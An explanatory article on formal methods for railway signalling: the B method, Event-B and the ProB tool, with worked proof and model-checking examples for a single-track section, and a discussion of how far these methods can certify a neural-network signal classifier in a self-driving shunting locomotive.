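# The B method and ProB for safety-critical systems, and what they can certify about learned components

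## What are the B method and ProB for, and why are learned components a problem?

The B method is a way of developing software in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They write the specification in set theory and logic and turn it into code in small steps, with a proof at each step. ProB is a tool that runs and simulates these specifications before any code exists and searches them for errors. Both developed largely through work on railways, where companies such as Siemens and Alstom use them for signalling and driverless metros. In the 2020s the group behind ProB began to ask how much of this assurance remains when a train also depends on a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples.

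### What testing can establish

When a driverless metro train approaches a platform where another train is still standing, software has to work out how fast the train may go at each point of the line and apply the brakes if it goes faster. Engineers usually split the job between two systems. Automatic train operation accelerates the train, slows it down and stops it at platforms. *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems* (Fowler and Graebner, 2023) describes the second system, automatic train protection, as one that continuously compares the train's actual speed with the safe limit and triggers the emergency brake when the train exceeds it. If the protection software computes that limit a little too high, or skips the comparison in some rare combination of circumstances, the train can hit the one in front.

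Software like this is safety-critical because its failure can injure or kill people. No one can promise that it will never fail. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", which leaves engineers to state how much risk is acceptable.

A safety integrity level (SIL) grades how dependable a safety function must be, from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Each level has a maximum rate of dangerous failures. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, the maximum for a function that works continuously is 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1 and drops tenfold with each level, to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. SIL 4 therefore allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. For railways, *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues,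 2026) gives a range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per hour for SIL 3 and SIL 4 together.

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) calculate how long software must run without failing to show that its failure rate is below such a ceiling. Suppose failures come at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of getting through t hours without one is then e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the test must be long enough that software failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ. For SIL 4, that is 300 million hours without a failure. For 99% confidence, the factor rises from 3 to 4.6.

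The table shows how this applies to each grade. Its railway examples come from *What is Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, a trade-press explainer from Railway-News, and are typical cases, not rules.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | The same in years, for one copy | Railway example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 | Train CCTV, speed indicator |
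| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 | Automatic train operation |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 | Low-speed depot signalling |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 | Main-line signalling |

A metro can test on many trains at once. A fleet of 100 trains running 20 hours a day would reach the SIL 1 figure in about five months, which is practical, but would need about 410 years to reach the SIL 4 figure.

Aviation engineers met the problem earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system against a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The expected time was over a million years with a single copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also considered whether engineers could repair each fault as they found it and extrapolate from the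 improvement. Fitting a curve to data from an earlier debugging experiment, they estimated that 23 faults in one program would have to be fixed before it met the requirement, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Computers have become faster, so a simulator can now get through centuries of operation in much less time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on a paper they had written two decades before. They answer that other doubts then matter more, above all whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result right or wrong can be trusted. Ladkin and Littlewood add the condition that the inputs in later service must follow exactly the same distribution as the inputs in the test. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that one particular combination of inputs switches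 on. That combination never appears in the operating records. If it occurs now and then in a new installation, the software fails there, however many hours it had run without failure before.

### Specifications, proofs and what they leave open

Tests are good at finding faults, but for the strict grades engineers need a further source of confidence, such as formal methods. A formal method is a mathematically rigorous technique for stating what a system must do and checking that it does so. The statement is called the specification, and in a formal method it has an exact meaning that a computer can analyse. An example is "no two trains ever occupy the same section of track". Ter Beek and colleagues note that formal analysis can cover every state that the model of the system allows, whereas a test samples the system's behaviour.

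This only establishes whether the software meets its specification, which engineers call verification. Checking whether the specification is the right one is called validation. Suppose the specification of the metro's protection system assumes that the brakes always slow the train at a certain rate. Even if the software is correctly proved to meet that specification, the train can still slide past its stopping point when there are wet leaves on the rails. Software requirements contain many such assumptions about hardware, surroundings and people. Ter Beek and colleagues explain that Event-B, a later form of B for modelling whole systems and not only programs, addresses this weakness.

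The proofs go into a safety case, the documented demonstration that a product complies with its safety requirements. The safety case also includes the test results, the hazard analysis and the conditions under which the claims hold. Independent assessors examine it before the railway puts the system into service.

Proof does not supply the missing failure rate, however. Littlewood and Strigini point out that practices aimed at removing faults, or proving their absence, support the claim that software is perfect but are not direct evidence that it fails less than once in a given number of hours. They also complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, IEC 61508 attaches a failure rate to each grade but recommends development methods for software instead of requiring anyone to demonstrate that rate.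 So a SIL 4 label on a program mainly indicates how strictly people developed it, and the failure rate is inferred from that. The European railway standards are similar and recommend formal methods for the upper grades.

### Where B and ProB came from

Jean-Raymond Abrial, a French computer scientist who died in May 2025, originated B in the 1980s. He had earlier devised Z, a mathematical notation for specifications, and B also covers the steps from specification to executable code. The train manufacturer Alstom worked with him on the first tools, which generated the statements to be proved and helped engineers prove them. Digilog, a French company now called CLEARSY, turned these tools into a commercial product, Atelier B, which companies use to write B programs, prove them and translate them into ordinary programming languages. B was tested early on the Paris metro, where the driverless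 line 14 became its best-known result.

ProB lets users run B specifications to see what they do. These specifications are mathematical, and for a long time nobody could simply run one; some researchers even argued that specifications at this level should not be executable. Michael Leuschel wrote the first version of ProB at the University of Southampton, and in 2005 he took the work to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, where his group still develops it. According to Leuschel's *ProB*, the core consists of more than 150,000 lines of Prolog, a programming language suited to searching for values that satisfy logical conditions. Users can step through a model by hand (animation), have the computer explore its reachable states for one that breaks a rule (model checking), or ask for values that satisfy a formula (constraint solving). Animation is important because it lets a signalling engineer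 with no training in logic watch the model and object that real trains don't behave like that. No proof can provide this check, since the objection is to the specification itself.

### A camera that reads signals

So far the engineers have been able to write down what the software should do. They often cannot do this for a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The Düsseldorf group faced this problem in KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying trains that use artificial intelligence. Its case study is a locomotive that drives itself around a shunting yard, where railways sort and assemble trains. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. A neural network finds and identifies the signals in camera images of the track, and conventional steering software uses the results to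 decide how far the locomotive may move.

In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) observe that three of the signs contain the same pair of semicircles and differ only in the angle. The semicircles are level in Sh0, which means stop, but at 45 degrees in Sh1 ("track free") and upright in Wn7, which both permit passage. The camera delivers raw pixel values, and it is very hard to define formally which arrays of pixels are pictures of an Sh0, which may appear in rain, at dusk or with a post in the way. Training avoids the need for a definition by adjusting the network's parameters, between 3 and 26 million of them in the versions that Roßbach and Leuschel trained, until the answers mostly agree with the labels that people have put on sample images. Without that definition, there is no specification to prove the resulting program against.

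It also makes two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a report of something that is not there, or that is really something else. A false negative is a failure to report something that is there. The worst case in the yard is a report of Sh1 where the sign shows Sh0, because the locomotive may then drive past a stop signal into whatever the signal was protecting. (This misreading counts as both a false positive for Sh1 and a false negative for Sh0.) A report of a stop signal where none exists is safe, but it halts the locomotive unnecessarily, and a train that never moves is useless. Gruteser and colleagues therefore measured the distance travelled in their simulations as well as the danger.

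When the network misses a signal, the harm depends on the design of the steering software. If the locomotive waits until it detects a signal permitting movement (Sh1), missing one causes a delay, but if it keeps moving until it detects a stop signal (Sh0), missing one can cause a collision.

The group had already written a B model of the yard and used ProB to check that the steering software keeps the locomotive out of danger. Roßbach and Leuschel report that this result depended on the perception system's output being correct. This is the same problem as the wet leaves, except that the assumption now has to hold for each camera image, and the engineers know in advance that it sometimes won't.

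### The network, the software around it, and each single output

When people speak of "verifying" a train with a neural network on board, they may mean any of three quite separate jobs.

One option is to prove something about the network itself, for instance that no change to an image below a certain size can alter the network's answer. Methods for such proofs exist, but Gruteser and colleagues note that they are difficult to scale to large networks. Such a proof also doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a network can be stable under small changes and still give the same wrong answer every time.

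Proving the software around the network is much closer to what B already does. In the model, the network is only a source of reports that may be right or wrong, and the proof concerns what the steering software does with them. Engineers can build in a safety shield, a formally specified layer that blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety condition, such as driving through a stop signal that the camera has detected. If the shield also has a map of the yard, it can stop the locomotive where the map shows a signal but the camera reports none. It cannot use the map alone to recognise a plausible error, such as a report of Sh1 when the signal there shows Sh0.

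Errors like that call for a check on each output while the train runs. In an architecture called certified control, the learned component must supply evidence for every answer. For a detected sign, this evidence, or certificate, consists of the image, the network's name for the sign, and the box that marks its position. A certificate checker, which is a short hand-written program, looks inside the box for the features that such a sign ought to have, and accepts or rejects the detection. Engineers can then rely on the checker without proving the network correct, and it is small enough that they can hope to verify it by established methods. However, the checker cannot catch signs that the network misses, because they produce no certificate. For those cases, Roßbach and Leuschel rely on other parts of the project, including the systematic generation of test cases.

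## How does the B method prove software correct?

A specification in B is a text called an abstract machine. It contains data, the conditions the data must always satisfy, and the operations that can change the data. A tool generates a list of logical statements from this text. If all of them are true, no sequence of operations can break the conditions.

### A machine for a stretch of single track

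Suppose a railway line narrows to a single track, which only one train may use at a time. Trains arrive at the entrance, wait, pass through and leave. In B, this could look as follows:

```
MACHINE SingleTrack
SETS TRAIN
VARIABLES waiting, inside
INVARIANT
  waiting ⊆ TRAIN  ∧
  inside ⊆ TRAIN  ∧
  waiting ∩ inside = ∅  ∧
  card(inside) ≤ 1
INITIALISATION
  waiting := ∅  ‖  inside := ∅
OPERATIONS
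  arrive(t) =
    PRE t ∈ TRAIN ∧ t ∉ waiting ∧ t ∉ inside
    THEN waiting := waiting ∪ {t} END ;
  enter(t) =
    PRE t ∈ waiting ∧ inside = ∅
    THEN waiting := waiting − {t}  ‖  inside := inside ∪ {t} END ;
  leave(t) =
    PRE t ∈ inside
    THEN inside := inside − {t} END
END
```

TRAIN is the set of all trains, and the machine does not specify how many there are. The two variables are the set of trains waiting at the entrance and the set of trains on the single track. The invariant is the condition that must hold in every reachable state. Here it has four parts: the waiting set contains only trains, the track set contains only trains, no train is in both sets, and the number of trains in the track set (card, for cardinality) is at most one. Both sets start empty. The sign ‖ means that two changes happen simultaneously, so enter(t) removes train t from the waiting set and adds it to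 the track set in a single step.

The condition after PRE is the operation's precondition, which the program does not test when it runs. Instead, whoever writes the code that calls enter(t) must prove that t is waiting and the track is empty at that point. *Foundations of the B Method* (Cansell and Méry, 2003) compares a machine to a desk calculator, whose user must make sure that an operation makes sense before pressing the button, for instance that it does not divide by zero. Calling an operation while its precondition is false may have any effect, including breaking the invariant.

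B also has guards, which begin with SELECT instead of PRE. An operation whose guard is false cannot take place at all.

### Turning an operation into a statement to prove

B describes each change to the data as a substitution. If S is a substitution and P a condition, [S]P is the condition that must hold before S so that P holds afterwards. When S is an assignment x := E, [S]P is P with every x replaced by E. For example, if the assignment is x := x + 1 and the condition is x ≤ 10, the replacement gives x + 1 ≤ 10, or x ≤ 9. This shows, without running the program, that x will be at most 10 after the assignment if it is at most 9 before.

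Cansell and Méry list a rule like this for every construct in the language. These are some of them:

| Substitution | What must hold before, so that P holds after |
|---|---|
| x := E | P with E in place of x |
| x := E ‖ y := F | P with E in place of x and F in place of y, both at once |
| S ; T (first S, then T) | [S][T]P |
| PRE G THEN S END | G ∧ [S]P |
| SELECT G THEN S END | G ⇒ [S]P |
| CHOICE S OR T END | [S]P ∧ [T]P |
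| x :∈ U (any member of U) | P for every possible value from U |

When a substitution leaves a choice open, P has to hold whichever way the choice goes.

A proof obligation is a logical statement, generated from the model, that someone must prove for the model to be correct. Write I for the invariant. The initialisation has to establish it, so one obligation is [Init]I. ClearSy's *B Language Reference Manual* gives the obligation for an operation with precondition P and substitution S as

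I ∧ P ⇒ [S]I

In words, if the invariant and the precondition hold before the operation, the invariant holds after it. For an operation with a guard, the guard takes the place of the precondition. Together these obligations work like mathematical induction. The invariant holds at the start and every operation preserves it, so it holds in every state the machine can reach.

For the single track, the initialisation is easy: the empty set is a subset of TRAIN, two empty sets share no members, and the cardinality of the empty set is 0. For enter(t), the substitution turns waiting into waiting − {t} and inside into inside ∪ {t}. Making these replacements in the four parts of the invariant gives four conditions to prove:

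| Condition to prove | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| waiting − {t} ⊆ TRAIN | The invariant gives waiting ⊆ TRAIN, and removing a train cannot change that. |
| inside ∪ {t} ⊆ TRAIN | The invariant gives inside ⊆ TRAIN. The precondition gives t ∈ waiting, and everything in waiting is a train. |
| (waiting − {t}) ∩ (inside ∪ {t}) = ∅ | The invariant says that waiting and inside have no train in common, and t is no longer waiting. |
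| card(inside ∪ {t}) ≤ 1 | The precondition gives inside = ∅, so inside ∪ {t} is just {t}, which has one member. |

Suppose the engineer forgets to write "inside = ∅" in the precondition. The proofs of the first three conditions still work, because they never used it. For the last condition, only the invariant's card(inside) ≤ 1 limits the number of trains on the track, and it allows a train u to be there already. Since t is waiting and no train is in both sets, u and t are different trains, so inside ∪ {t} has two members. The obligation is false, so no prover can prove it. An engineer who looks at the unproved condition sees that the hypotheses lack the requirement that the track be empty, which is the missing precondition.

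The size of TRAIN does not appear in the proof, so the proof holds for any number of trains. Cansell and Méry contrast this with model checking, which explores states one by one and needs a specific number of trains. However, they add that the mathematics can become complex and the proofs difficult.

An invariant can be true in every reachable state even though its proof fails. Suppose enter(t) tested a flag called busy instead of looking at the set inside. If every operation keeps the flag up to date, the program is correct. But the hypothesis busy = FALSE does not by itself imply that inside is empty, so the proof of card(inside ∪ {t}) ≤ 1 fails. The engineer has to add the link between the flag and the set to the invariant and prove that every operation preserves it.

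The opposite mistake, writing conditions that contradict each other, is more dangerous because it makes everything provable. Suppose a machine has a constant for the speed limit, and one line requires it to be above 80 while another requires it to be below 60. No number satisfies both. Since a false hypothesis implies anything, every obligation that has these two lines among its hypotheses is trivially true. Ruíz Barradas, Burdy and Déharbe (2020), in *Existence Proof Obligations for Constraints, Properties and Invariants in Atelier B*, note that such a contradiction essentially voids the whole development. They remedy this with a further kind of obligation, which requires engineers, as soon as they state the conditions, to show that suitable values exist.

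### Refinement: from a set to a flag

A set is a convenient way to state the rule, but a program does not need one to remember a single train. It can keep a Boolean variable, busy, for whether the track is occupied and another variable, cur, for the train that occupies it. Replacing an abstract model by a more concrete one that provably keeps its promised behaviour is called refinement:

```
REFINEMENT SingleTrack_r
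REFINES SingleTrack
VARIABLES waiting, busy, cur
INVARIANT
  busy ∈ BOOL  ∧  cur ∈ TRAIN  ∧
  (busy = TRUE ⇒ inside = {cur})  ∧
  (busy = FALSE ⇒ inside = ∅)
INITIALISATION
  waiting := ∅  ‖  busy := FALSE  ‖  cur :∈ TRAIN
OPERATIONS
  arrive(t) = BEGIN waiting := waiting ∪ {t} END ;
  enter(t) =
    BEGIN waiting := waiting − {t} ‖ busy := TRUE ‖ cur := t END ;
  leave(t) = BEGIN busy := FALSE END
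END
```

The last two lines of the invariant are the gluing invariant, which links the new variables to the old one. When busy is FALSE, the value of cur does not matter, so the initialisation may pick any train.

To prove that the new enter(t) refines the old one, let S be the old substitution, T the new one, P the old precondition and J the invariant of the refinement. The obligation is

I ∧ J ∧ P ⇒ [T]⟨S⟩J

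The angle-bracket notation comes from *GeneSyst* (2010), which describes a tool for analysing the behaviour of B models and gives the equivalent formula for events. ⟨S⟩J means that S has at least one outcome in which J holds. So whatever the new operation does, the old one could have done something that matches it. One match is enough because the old operation may have left open a choice that the new one settles. An ordinary assignment has only one outcome, so ⟨S⟩J is then the same as [S]J.

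Both versions of enter(t) change waiting in the same way, and cur receives a train. What remains is the gluing invariant. Replacing busy by TRUE, cur by t and inside by inside ∪ {t} gives two conditions:

- TRUE = TRUE ⇒ inside ∪ {t} = {t}. The old precondition gives inside = ∅, so the two sets are equal.
- TRUE = FALSE ⇒ inside ∪ {t} = ∅. TRUE is not FALSE, so this holds whatever is in the set.

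If the programmer had forgotten to set busy to TRUE, the proof would fail. The track was empty before, so busy would still be FALSE, and the gluing invariant would require inside ∪ {t} to be empty although t is in it.

Refinement preserves the properties that engineers have already proved, so they can do the hard reasoning on the simple model and add the detail later. For example, once they have proved that at most one train is on the track, they don't have to prove it again when they add detail.

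The refined enter(t) no longer has a precondition. Under ClearSy's manual, refinements may weaken preconditions, and the final version must have none. The calling code must still satisfy the original precondition, so it needs a way to check whether the track is free. The machine could offer another operation that returns TRUE exactly when inside = ∅. Its refinement would return TRUE exactly when busy = FALSE, and the gluing invariant guarantees that the two answers agree.

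### From B0 to running code

The final refinement is called the implementation. Engineers write it in B0, the part of B that a translator can turn directly into a programming language. B0 has integers, Booleans, arrays, assignments, IF and CASE branches, loops and calls to other operations. It does not have open choices, the simultaneous ‖, or sets like `waiting`.

In the example, waiting therefore has to become an array. The implementation first gives TRAIN a definite value, say the numbers 0 to 99. Only here does the number of trains become fixed, and none of the earlier proofs depends on it. An array wt then holds a Boolean for each train, with the gluing invariant that t ∈ waiting exactly when wt(t) = TRUE. The operation enter(t) becomes three assignments in sequence:

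wt(t) := FALSE ; busy := TRUE ; cur := t

The initialisation must now choose a definite train for cur, for example 0.

B0 also adds proof obligations, because a computer's numbers and arrays are finite. According to ClearSy, engineers must prove that every integer in a B0 expression, and every arithmetic result, is within the range the target computer can represent. They must also prove that every array index is within the array. These proofs rule out overflows and out-of-range accesses, two common programming errors, before the program runs.

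Loops need more care. Suppose a display in the station shows how many trains are waiting. The specification can simply say card(waiting), but B0 has no such function, so the program has to go through the array and count. It uses a counter nn and a position ii, both starting at 0. At each pass it adds 1 to nn if wt(ii) is TRUE, and then adds 1 to ii, until ii reaches 100. The engineer has to supply two things for the proof:

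- The loop invariant is a condition that holds before and after every pass. Here, nn is the number of waiting trains with numbers below ii, and ii is between 0 and 100.
- The variant is a whole number that is never negative and gets smaller with every pass. Here it is 100 − ii.

The variant shows that the loop ends. When it does, ii is 100, and by the loop invariant nn has counted every waiting train.

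A translator then produces the source code. In C, enter(t) would look roughly like this:

```
void enter(int t) {
    wt[t] = false;
    busy = true;
    cur = t;
}
```

*How to Model System Properties in a Software Formal Model* (Lecomte, 2024) describes the generated code as readable and so close to the model that people can check it easily. Lecomte is research director at CLEARSY, whose translators produce Ada, C and, since 2023, Rust.

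Writing all the intermediate steps by hand is laborious, but a tool called BART can do part of the work. According to Atelier B's product description, BART generates refinements and implementations from a set of rules that users can extend. Its output is ordinary B with its own proof obligations, so a bad rule should cause a proof to fail.

### What Atelier B proves and what people prove

Atelier B generates the proof obligations automatically, but it can't always prove them automatically, because no algorithm can decide every statement in B's mathematics. Its automatic prover handles as many as it can, and users prove the rest with its interactive prover.

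*The Atelier B Proof System and Its Improvements* (Lecomte, 2018) describes the automatic prover, which a signalling engineer at Alstom created in the early 1990s. The prover derives new facts from the hypotheses and breaks the goal into simpler goals until it reaches ones it treats as axioms. An obligation may come with hundreds or even thousands of hypotheses, most of which do not help prove it. Users can set the prover's level of effort, called its "force", from 0 to 3. At higher forces, the prover derives more facts but is likely to run into infinite loops.

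The tutorial demonstrates this on a small machine that manages resources and has 30 proof obligations. Force 0 proves 24 of them and force 2 brings the total to 28, while forces 1 and 3 add none. The user opens the interactive prover for the last two. For one of them, the prover splits the goal into two cases, depending on whether a resource is available. The user then finishes the proof by calling a second prover, which is better at pure logic with few hypotheses. Atelier B saves the sequence of commands, and the same sequence also proves the other obligation.

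Real projects are much larger. Lecomte's 2024 talk gives figures for a train protection system from 2015, which had 23,000 obligations. The prover handled 83% automatically, leaving about 3,900 for people to guide. The engineers also added 3,000 mathematical rules of their own to help it. A single false rule could let the prover accept a false obligation, so the rules need proofs too. Atelier B proved 85% of them automatically, leaving about 450 for people to justify.

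An unproved obligation can mean two things. The statement may be false, as with the missing precondition, and then the engineer has to correct the model. Or it may be true but too hard for the automatic prover, and then the engineer has to find a proof. The prover does not tell these cases apart. (ProB can help by searching for a state that makes the statement false.)

Saved proofs also make it hard to improve the prover. A saved proof alternates between a person's commands and runs of the automatic prover, and each command fits the goal that the prover left at that point. If a new version left a different goal, the next command might fail. According to Lecomte, this is why CLEARSY has kept the main prover unchanged since 1998. It has instead connected Atelier B to outside provers such as Z3 and Vampire and, between 2022 and 2024, to generative AI that writes proof scripts. A wrong script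 only wastes time, as long as Atelier B accepts a proof only after replaying its script successfully.

*Applying the B Method*, a training page for Atelier B, says that users can generate code from a project with unproved obligations, but that this code comes with no guarantee.

### Event-B and the world outside the program

An Event-B model consists of events rather than operations that another part of the program calls, such as enter(t) in the machine above. Each event has a guard and may occur whenever that guard is true. This suits systems in which many things happen independently, such as trains moving, signals changing and sensors reporting. The proof that an event preserves the invariant is the same as before, with the guard in place of the precondition.

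Refinement differs more between classical B and Event-B. In classical B, a refined operation may have a weaker precondition, so it works in more situations than the original. In Event-B, a refined event must have a guard at least as strong as the original's. The refined event can then occur only where the original could, so the refined system never does anything that the abstract model does not allow. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) states this guard requirement for its model of a self-driving car's safety system.

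Guards that are too strong would halt the system without violating any safety invariant, since a railway where no train ever moves satisfies them all. Cansell and Méry therefore include an obligation to prove that at least one event is always possible. The single track meets this obligation because a train inside can leave, a waiting train can enter if the track is empty, and a new train can arrive if no train is inside or waiting.

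An Event-B refinement can also add new events, which classical B does not allow. For example, a refinement of the single-track model might add an event in which the entrance signal turns green. Such an event may change only the new variables, so the state of the abstract model stays the same. New events also need a variant, as loops do, to show that they cannot go on forever and keep the old events from occurring.

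Sometimes a refined event drops a parameter of the abstract event. The abstract event leave(t) names the departing train, but the refined event needs no t because cur records which train is inside. To complete the proof, the engineer must give the value of t that the abstract event would have used. *Proof Hints for Event-B* (2012) calls this value a witness. Here the witness is t = cur. If busy is TRUE, the gluing invariant gives inside = {cur}, so cur is a train that can leave, and the track is empty afterwards.

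The greatest benefit of Event-B is that engineers can model the program's surroundings. So far, the proofs have concerned only `inside`, the program's record of where the trains are, but a collision depends on where the trains really are. Lecomte makes the same point about train protection software, which is specified to "brake if not authorized to go forward" rather than to avoid collisions.

To model the real track, add a variable on_track for the trains that physically have at least one carriage on the single section. What the railway wants is card(on_track) ≤ 1. Since the program already guarantees card(inside) ≤ 1, it is enough to prove that on_track ⊆ inside, which means that the program's record includes every train that is really there. Trying to prove this brings out two assumptions:

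- When a train drives onto the track, on_track grows. The proof works only if the program has already put that train into inside, so drivers must never pass the signal without permission.
- When the program carries out leave(t), inside shrinks. The proof works only if t is no longer in on_track, so the sensor at the exit must not report a departure until the last carriage has left the section.

Suppose the sensor reacts to the front of the train. The program then declares the track free while most of the train is still on it, and the next train can run into the carriages even though every proof about the program is correct. In the Event-B model, this mistake appears as a proof obligation that nobody can prove. The engineers can then move the sensor, count the carriages, or make the program wait longer.

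Ter Beek and colleagues report a case like this at Alstom. The company had used classical B to show that the software in the trackside computer of its Urbalis 400 signalling system met its specification, but this could not show that the algorithm itself kept trains apart. Alstom, CLEARSY and the Düsseldorf group therefore built Event-B models that linked the trains' actual positions to the protective zones the software calculated around them.

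### Where the proofs stop

*Applying the B Method* leaves people to check that a B model matches requirements written in ordinary language, which can be hard even for experts. Lecomte shows one rule from a train protection specification about whether a train has too much energy to stop in time. The rule takes a paragraph in English and becomes a single formula in B that fills a slide with small print. A reviewer has to decide whether the two mean the same thing, and Lecomte calls this kind of checking "(quite) unsatisfactory".

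Event-B makes the assumptions about the drivers and the sensor explicit, but it cannot show that they are true. The railway needs other evidence for them, such as tests of the sensor and rules for the drivers.

The proofs also do not cover how the program is translated and run. CLEARSY has not proved its code generator correct, the compiler that follows could introduce errors, and the chip may fail even if both work perfectly. *Applying the B Method* recommends using two different code generators, running both versions and comparing their results. CLEARSY's safety computer requires four versions of the software and two processors to agree, and it stops or restarts if they diverge.

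This protects against a faulty translator or a failing chip, but not against a wrong input. If the exit sensor reports a departure while a carriage is still on the single track, all the copies set busy to FALSE, so comparing them reveals no error.

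## How does ProB animate, check and simulate a B model?

The proofs for the SingleTrack machine guarantee that two trains never share the track. ProB runs the machine so that people can also see what the trains do. TRAIN is a deferred set, which means the machine doesn't specify its members. ProB works with actual values, so it must first give TRAIN a definite size. Suppose the user chooses two trains, t1 and t2.

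### Stepping through a model

An operation is enabled in a state if some parameter values make its guard true there. ProB treats preconditions like guards for this purpose, so it offers enter(t) only when t is a waiting train and the track is empty.

After the initialisation both sets are empty, and ProB lists two possible steps, arrive(t1) and arrive(t2). When the user clicks on arrive(t1), ProB adds t1 to the waiting set and lists arrive(t2) and enter(t1). If the user then picks arrive(t2), both trains are waiting and the list becomes enter(t1) and enter(t2). ProB also shows the current value of each variable and the steps so far, and the user can go back and choose a different step.

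Vu (2025), in *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models*, calls it animation when a person picks each step and simulation when the computer does. An animation covers a tiny part of what a model can do, but it can raise questions that nobody thought to address in the invariant. In the last state above, t2 may enter first although t1 arrived first, because the machine keeps waiting trains in a set, not a queue. A signalling engineer would notice this at once and could say whether it matters. Users can save the steps of an animation and replay them after changing the model, to check that they still work.

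### Finding the parameter values

ProB finds parameter values itself, whereas an older animator, part of the BToolkit, only checked values that the user supplied. Finding them is easy for the single track, where ProB can try each train, but much harder for other guards. Suppose an operation needs a route through a station, and the model represents a route as a relation that links each track section to the next. With 10 sections there are 100 possible links and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ possible relations, far too many to try one by one.

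Leuschel (2016), in *Formal Model-Based Constraint Solving and Document Generation*, compares this task with execution and proof. Executing {2, 3, 5} ∩ 4..6 means following a fixed procedure, which gives {5}. A proof can show that x + n > 0 whenever x ≥ 0 and n > 0, for infinitely many values at once, but it does not produce any values. Constraint solving means finding values that make a formula true, such as x = 0 and n = 2 for

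x ≥ 0 ∧ n > 0 ∧ x + n ∈ {2, 3}

ProB usually has to find all solutions, not just one. If it misses a parameter value that satisfies a guard, it misses a possible step and perhaps a dangerous state that the step leads to.

Prolog, the language of ProB's core, has a built-in search that tries a value, continues, and goes back to try another if the first fails. ProB reduces this search with a library for finite domains, which keeps a range of possible values for each integer variable and narrows it as far as the formula allows. In the example, x + n is at most 3 and n is at least 1, so x must be between 0 and 2, and n between 1 and 3. The search starts after this narrowing. Trying x = 0 leaves 2 and 3 for n, x = 1 leaves 1 and 2, and x = 2 leaves only 1, so there are five solutions.

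Ranges are not enough for sets and relations, so for these ProB uses co-routines, which are computations that can pause until the data they need are available. For instance, a condition on the length of train t can wait until t has a value. *Constraint-Based Deadlock Checking of High-Level Specifications* (Hallerstede and Leuschel, 2011) explains that a computation that would have to choose among possible solutions first estimates how many there are, then pauses. ProB resumes the computation with the lowest estimate first, because a good early choice may determine many of the others.

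ProB also has several ways to store a set. If it knows all the members, it puts them in a search tree, where it can look them up quickly even if there are very many. If it knows only some of them, it uses a list with gaps. An infinite set or function stays in symbolic form, as a formula. Leuschel's example is the integer square root:

isqrt = λn.(n ∈ ℕ | max({i | i² ≤ n}))

The function isqrt maps any natural number n to the largest integer whose square is at most n. Because it has infinitely many inputs, ProB cannot store it as a table. ProB keeps the definition instead and applies it when it needs a value, such as isqrt(1234567890) = 35136.

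No solver can handle every formula in B, because the language is too expressive. Fermat's Last Theorem can be written in one line of B, and Leuschel does not expect ProB to decide by itself whether it is true. Hallerstede and Leuschel found that the finite-domain library did not detect even the contradiction between x > y and y ≥ x when the numbers had no bounds. They added a time limit, after which ProB falls back on its own slower arithmetic, and made ProB detect when a formula contains both a condition and its negation.

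### Checking every reachable state

The model checker automates the clicking and follows every branch. Leuschel, Butler and colleagues (2007), in *Symmetry Reduction for B by Permutation Flooding*, give the algorithm, which in its basic form goes like this:

1. Put the starting state in a queue and record it as seen.
2. If the queue is empty, stop and report that there is no error. Otherwise take a state from the front.
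3. If this state breaks the invariant, or if no operation is enabled in it (a deadlock), stop and report the path that led there.
4. Otherwise, work out every enabled operation, with every possible parameter value, and the state it leads to. Record each state not seen before and add it to the queue.
5. Go back to step 2.

If ProB always adds new states to the end of the queue, the search is breadth-first. It examines all states one step from the start, then all states two steps away, and so on. The first error it finds therefore has a shortest possible path. If ProB always adds new states to the front, the search is depth-first and follows one branch as far as it can. ProB can also mix the two strategies at random.

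This is the complete breadth-first search for the single track with two trains:

| State | waiting | inside | Enabled operations and where they lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | ∅ | arrive(t1) → 2, arrive(t2) → 3 |
| 2 | {t1} | ∅ | arrive(t2) → 4, enter(t1) → 5 |
| 3 | {t2} | ∅ | arrive(t1) → 4, enter(t2) → 6 |
| 4 | {t1, t2} | ∅ | enter(t1) → 7, enter(t2) → 8 |
| 5 | ∅ | {t1} | arrive(t2) → 7, leave(t1) → 1 |
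| 6 | ∅ | {t2} | arrive(t1) → 8, leave(t2) → 1 |
| 7 | {t2} | {t1} | leave(t1) → 3 |
| 8 | {t1} | {t2} | leave(t2) → 2 |

From state 5 onwards, every operation leads to a state that ProB has already found, so the queue is empty after state 8. All eight states satisfy the invariant, and each has at least one enabled operation.

Now suppose the engineer forgets "inside = ∅" in the precondition of enter(t), the mistake that made a proof fail earlier. In state 7, t2 can then enter while t1 is still on the track. This leads to a ninth state, and ProB reports the path to it:

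```
                  waiting     inside
INITIALISATION    ∅           ∅
arrive(t1)        {t1}        ∅
arrive(t2)        {t1, t2}    ∅
enter(t1)         {t2}        {t1}
enter(t2)         ∅           {t1, t2}    invariant violated
```

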